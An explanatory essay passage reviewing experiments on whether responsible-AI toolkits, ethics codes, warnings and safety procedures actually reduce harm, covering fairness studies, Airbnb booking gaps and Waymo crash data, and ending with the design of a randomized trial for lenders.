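Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Suppose 100 teams receive a toolkit and 80 of them can use it. A usability study would report a success rate of 80%. But if half of those 80 teams change how they work, half of those 40 narrow a gap between groups, and half of those 20 do so in a way that helps people, then only 10 of the original 100 teams have reduced harm.

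Direct evidence of less harm would be enough on its own, but results at the other levels would help explain the reduction or show where a tool failed.

### What toolmakers test

Most published evaluations of responsible AI tools test only whether people can use them. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools of different kinds, chosen from a set of 243. Only four of the publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective.

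In a typical evaluation, one person tries the tool alone for a short session, often on a public dataset such as American census records from 1994. This doesn't test whether the person could persuade a manager to allow time for the tool or persuade colleagues to act on its results, as they would have to at work.

Ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many of these tools are meant to make practitioners stop and question how they usually work, yet evaluators tend to praise tools that fit into existing routines. If a checklist prompted a team to ask a good question and delay a release by a week, evaluators would probably rate it poorly for convenience.

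Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They work in industry research and point out that companies may run evaluations they never publish, but a lender choosing a tool can't use those results.

In the larger count by Kuehnert and colleagues, only 82 of 226 tools showed any sign of validation, and the makers of some of those had tested only the code. Such tests can show that a program runs, but not that practitioners can use it, let alone that it reduces harm.

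Controlled experiments are even rarer. The review by Deng and colleagues includes only two. Two others, both small, were published in 2026, after the period the review covers.

### Reading a code of ethics

One simple way to influence engineers is to give them a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

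Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online.

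Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could either copy work data to a personal drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code (10%) and 6 of the 56 who hadn't (11%) would have copied the data.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to 31 percentage points. The control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the comparison measures the code's effect on top of that message, which may be smaller than its effect alone. Participants were also only describing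 what they would do, without the pressure of a deadline or a manager.

The students' answers hint that knowing about a real failure might work better. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company hid its cars' real emissions during official tests. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write software to cheat a test. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to write such software (p = 0.013). The students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who recognised it may have differed in other ways. Still, telling engineers about a real failure is easy, and another experiment has tested something similar.

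### A story and a toolkit

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, compared a short story with a fairness toolkit. They recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience and didn't mention fairness in the invitation. Each participant spent about an hour building a model with neither. At least a day later, each built a second model on different data. This time, six had the story, a short passage about biased lending or a similar problem, at the top of their instructions, and six had Aequitas, a toolkit that displays gaps between groups.

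One task was to predict credit risk, and the other was to predict income so that a state could allocate housing aid. The researchers watched each session and counted how many of 12 responsible steps the person took. They also compared the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong, between the disadvantaged group and everyone else.

| Average result | Before the story | With the story | Before the toolkit | With the toolkit |
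|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible steps, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates (1 is equal) | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

People in both groups took more of the steps, and the increases are too large to attribute to chance. Dividing the average increase by its standard deviation gives an effect size of about 3.8 for the story and 2.6 for the toolkit. (The paper swaps these two figures.) The toolkit produced the larger average increase, but its effect varied more from person to person.

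Only the toolkit clearly made the finished models fairer. With it, the ratio of false discovery rates fell most of the way to 1. The smaller improvement after the story could easily be due to chance. This is to be expected, because a story can motivate someone to look for a gap but doesn't show how large the gap is.

The main flaw is that everyone worked without help first. By the second session they knew the format and what the researchers were likely to ask, so some of the improvement may come from practice. This is harder to judge because the list of 12 steps includes ordinary good work, such as comparing several models and tuning their settings. Of the five steps that explicitly concern groups or bias, the story added about one and the toolkit about two. One of the toolkit's two was auditing the model for bias, which Aequitas is designed to do.

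The groups also differed in gender by chance. Three of the six people who read the story were women, while all six in the toolkit group were men. All three women said they could relate to the applicants the story described. With so few participants, the experiment can't show how much this difference mattered.

The study also does not show that fairness came without a loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by three points with the toolkit. That drop could be due to chance, but the researchers calculate that they had only a 17% probability of detecting a medium-sized effect on accuracy.

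### Warnings and bias charts

In the other 2026 experiment, *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández tested help that appears while someone is building a model. Participants recruited online had ten minutes to build a mortgage-approval model from 10,000 records of American mortgage applications. They used a simple website where they ticked the columns the model should use and picked one of three algorithms.

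All participants saw their model's accuracy. A random half also got a warning if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity, and after training they saw a bar chart of the true positive rate for each group. They could ignore both the warning and the chart.

People who saw the warning and chart used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive columns in their final model, compared with 2.35 for those who did not. The largest gap in true positive rates averaged 4.7 percentage points with the warning and chart and 14.2 points without them. A randomly chosen model from the half who saw them would have a smaller gap than one from the other half about 80% of the time.

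That is a large effect for a line of text and a chart, and a toolmaker could copy the idea with little effort. Participants rated the website slightly less easy to use with the additions (68.0 against 72.1 out of 100). Those who saw the charts rated their own models slightly less acceptable for real lending decisions, even though those models had smaller gaps. Both differences could be due to chance, but the second would make sense, since the other participants saw no chart that might have raised concerns about their models.

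The participants were members of the public with some college education, so the results may not carry over to professional engineers. After assigning 48 people to groups, the researchers excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions. Seven were excluded from each group, which is reassuring, but the warning could have affected who was excluded. The same people got both the warning and the chart, so it's impossible to tell which one worked.

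A more basic problem with the gap is that the records show which applications lenders approved, not who would have repaid. A true positive is therefore an applicant whom both the original lender and the model approved. If that lender wrongly refused reliable Black applicants, the calculation leaves them out, so a model could repeat every one of those refusals and still have no gap.

### Better data, reminders and written advice

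*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these experiments and has the most useful design. The researchers asked about 400 programmers to build models that predicted people's scores on a standard mathematics test from details that might appear in a job application. They then had each model predict scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

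The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one of four groups:

- The control group got training data that left out some kinds of people, as convenient datasets often do.
- Another group got representative data.
- A third got the flawed data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last got the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for missing people.

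According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered, the flawed data were biased against women, in line with the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy within each group. They used matched-pair tests on gender to check the finished models for bias.

Better data mattered most, and the researchers concluded that flawed training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit came from the programmers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when their data were good. This is plausible because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. For the lender, it suggests that repairing the upload page and collecting the missing applications could improve the model both directly and by encouraging its programmers to work more on it.

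The reminder made models more accurate without making them much less biased. To see how this can happen, recall that the average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts that a programmer can influence:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Suppose models underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, and their predictions scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 12. Ignoring noise in the scores themselves, the mean squared error is 10² + 12² = 244. If a reminder makes programmers more careful and the scatter falls to 8, the error drops to 10² + 8² = 164. The models are much more accurate, but they still underestimate women's scores by 10 points. A company that judged its reminder by overall accuracy would think it had solved the problem.

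Programmers who understood the written advice reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and they built worse models than programmers who got only the reminder. The researchers chose at random who received the advice, but not who understood it, so those who understood it may have been better statisticians who would have built less biased models anyway. A company that circulates such advice has to judge it by the results of everyone who receives it.

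The experiment also tested whether biased programmers write biased code. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased models. But two men's errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's models. Hiring a more varied team might therefore help even if no member is individually less biased.

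These findings have limits. About 80% of the programmers were doing graded homework at a university boot camp and had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. The researchers' registered plan was to hire 200 developers as well, but they ended up with 60 freelancers. They registered the plan 17 days after the listed start date, so early results could have influenced it. The four-page summary gives almost no effect sizes, so a manager can't use it to estimate the value of better data.

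The experiment can't show how much bias comes from flawed labels, because its labels were scores on a standard test, which are more objective than most labels engineers use at work.

### From metrics to people

All three of these modelling experiments measured only the models' scores on a metric. None of the models was used to decide who got a loan, a benefit or a job. Boyd's experiment with datasheets didn't measure real-world outcomes either, only the earlier step of whether people raised an ethical problem.

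Studies of several real systems have the same limit. Those of the hospital algorithm, Meta's housing advertisements and the face software in Gender Shades measured selections, impressions and error rates, respectively, not whether anyone was better off.

Airbnb, the home-rental company, measures something closer to what its customers want. Since 2020 it has compared how often guests of different perceived races succeed in booking a home in the United States. For 2021 it reported a success rate of 94.1% for guests perceived as White and 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. The gap was 2.7 points, and attempts by guests perceived as Black failed about 46% more often (8.6% against 5.9%). The company has since reported that the gap has narrowed.

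Much of Airbnb's work to reduce discrimination was product design. It hid a guest's photograph from the host until the host had accepted the booking, and it let more guests book a home without the host's approval. These changes limit a host's opportunity to discriminate. Engineers would not have found them by using a fairness toolkit, because toolkits are for examining a model's predictions.

Booking success rates are better evidence than counts of advertisements shown, because a successful booking is a real benefit. But the figures come from Airbnb and cover only people who try to book. If the most frequently rejected guests switch to hotels, the success rate among the remaining guests rises and the gap narrows, even though no host has changed. Airbnb also made several changes over the same years, while the pandemic changed where people travelled and how many homes were available. A narrower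 gap is consistent with Airbnb's changes having worked, but it can't show which of them did or how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the most direct evidence on harm, because crashes are easier to count than wrongful refusals and human drivers provide a baseline. Researchers compare the cars' crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers in the same cities.

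Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most detailed comparison. Its study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though this figure has a wide margin of uncertainty because such crashes are rare.

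The researchers work for Waymo, so independent replication would be valuable. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, but human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many injury crashes were missing from the benchmark data. An error in that estimate could change the percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain reductions of this size.

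The mileage is still too small to draw firm conclusions about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving would result in fewer than one death on average. Under the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean test runs, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below the national average.

Even so, no study of fairness tools has produced this kind of evidence, which is based on a count of injured people and a sensible comparison.

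### Why a good record doesn't identify the cause

Waymo's record reflects the whole service, so comparing it with human drivers can't isolate the effect of the company's hazard analysis, testing and release controls. The cars also have sensors covering every direction, avoid the risks of drunk, texting or sleeping drivers, and operate only in places and weather the company chooses. They might have been safer than the average driver even with much weaker procedures, but they might also have been dangerous without them, as Uber's test car was in 2018.

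Measuring what the procedures contributed would require comparison with a similar company that had the same cars but skipped the procedures, and none exists. Comparing the same company before and after it adopted a procedure isn't much better, because the later software would also have been trained on more data.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because companies often adopt a new procedure just after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a team averages four serious incidents a year, but the number varies by chance from one to eight. After a year with eight, its managers introduce hazard analysis. The team will probably have about four incidents the next year even if the hazard analysis does nothing, and the managers will believe that they have halved the number.

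Companies that choose to adopt a procedure probably differ from those that don't. They may have more money, more experienced engineers or a manager who listens. Any of these could reduce harm even without the procedure.

### A study that could find out

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. Berman and colleagues suggest comparing teams that use a tool with a control group, as education researchers do when they test a new curriculum. Schools are also difficult places to run experiments, since pupils change class and teachers go on strike, yet the US Department of Education maintains a public collection of judgements on which studies are sound.

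Imagine that several lenders want to introduce hazard analysis and fairness tests. They can't train every team at once, so some teams have to wait in any case. If a lottery decides the order, the teams still waiting form a fair control group, and no team goes without permanently. The effect is then

effect = (change in teams that have started) − (change in teams still waiting)

Suppose the share of borrowers with serious arrears, meaning at least three missed payments, falls from 6.0% to 4.5% in the teams that have started using the procedures. Over the same months, it falls from 6.0% to 5.5% in the teams still waiting to start, perhaps because the economy has improved. The estimated effect of the procedures is the difference between the two declines, a reduction of one percentage point.

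The study would need a lot of teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious arrears from 5% to 4%, a simple trial that assigned borrowers one at a time would need about 6,700 in each half. But everyone who borrows through one team's product faces the same model, so their results are partly alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of borrowers per team and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With 1,000 borrowers per team and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Each half then needs about 74,000 borrowers, or 74 teams. Raising the number of borrowers per team to 10,000 would reduce this only to 68 teams. Figures from before the trial would cut the number further, but one company would still struggle to run such a study alone. A regulator or an industry group could organise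 it.

The researchers also have to choose outcome measures that the procedures don't distort. Teams that adopt incident reports will report more incidents, so their products will appear to have become more dangerous. Credit bureau records would be more reliable, because the bureau collects them in the same way for every lender and doesn't know which teams have started using the procedures. To count wrongful refusals, lenders in both halves of the trial would also need to lend to some randomly chosen applicants who score just below their cut-offs.

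Some practical problems would remain. Engineers might hear about the new tests from colleagues in other teams and start using them before their turn, which would make the effect look smaller. Toolmakers change their software every few months, so the study should record which version each team used. Some teams will attend the training and then ignore it. The analysis should still count them among the teams that started, just as a company has to count every programmer who received written advice and didn't follow it.

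Berman and colleagues also recommend writing down in advance the steps by which a tool is supposed to work, so that researchers can check each one. For the lenders, the steps might be that teams run the tests, find gaps, change their models and approve more applicants who would repay, and that fewer borrowers then end up in arrears. If arrears didn't fall, researchers could see whether the teams had never run the tests or had run them but not changed their models. They could also find that the gap in wrongful refusals had closed but more of the newly approved borrowers had fallen behind on their payments.
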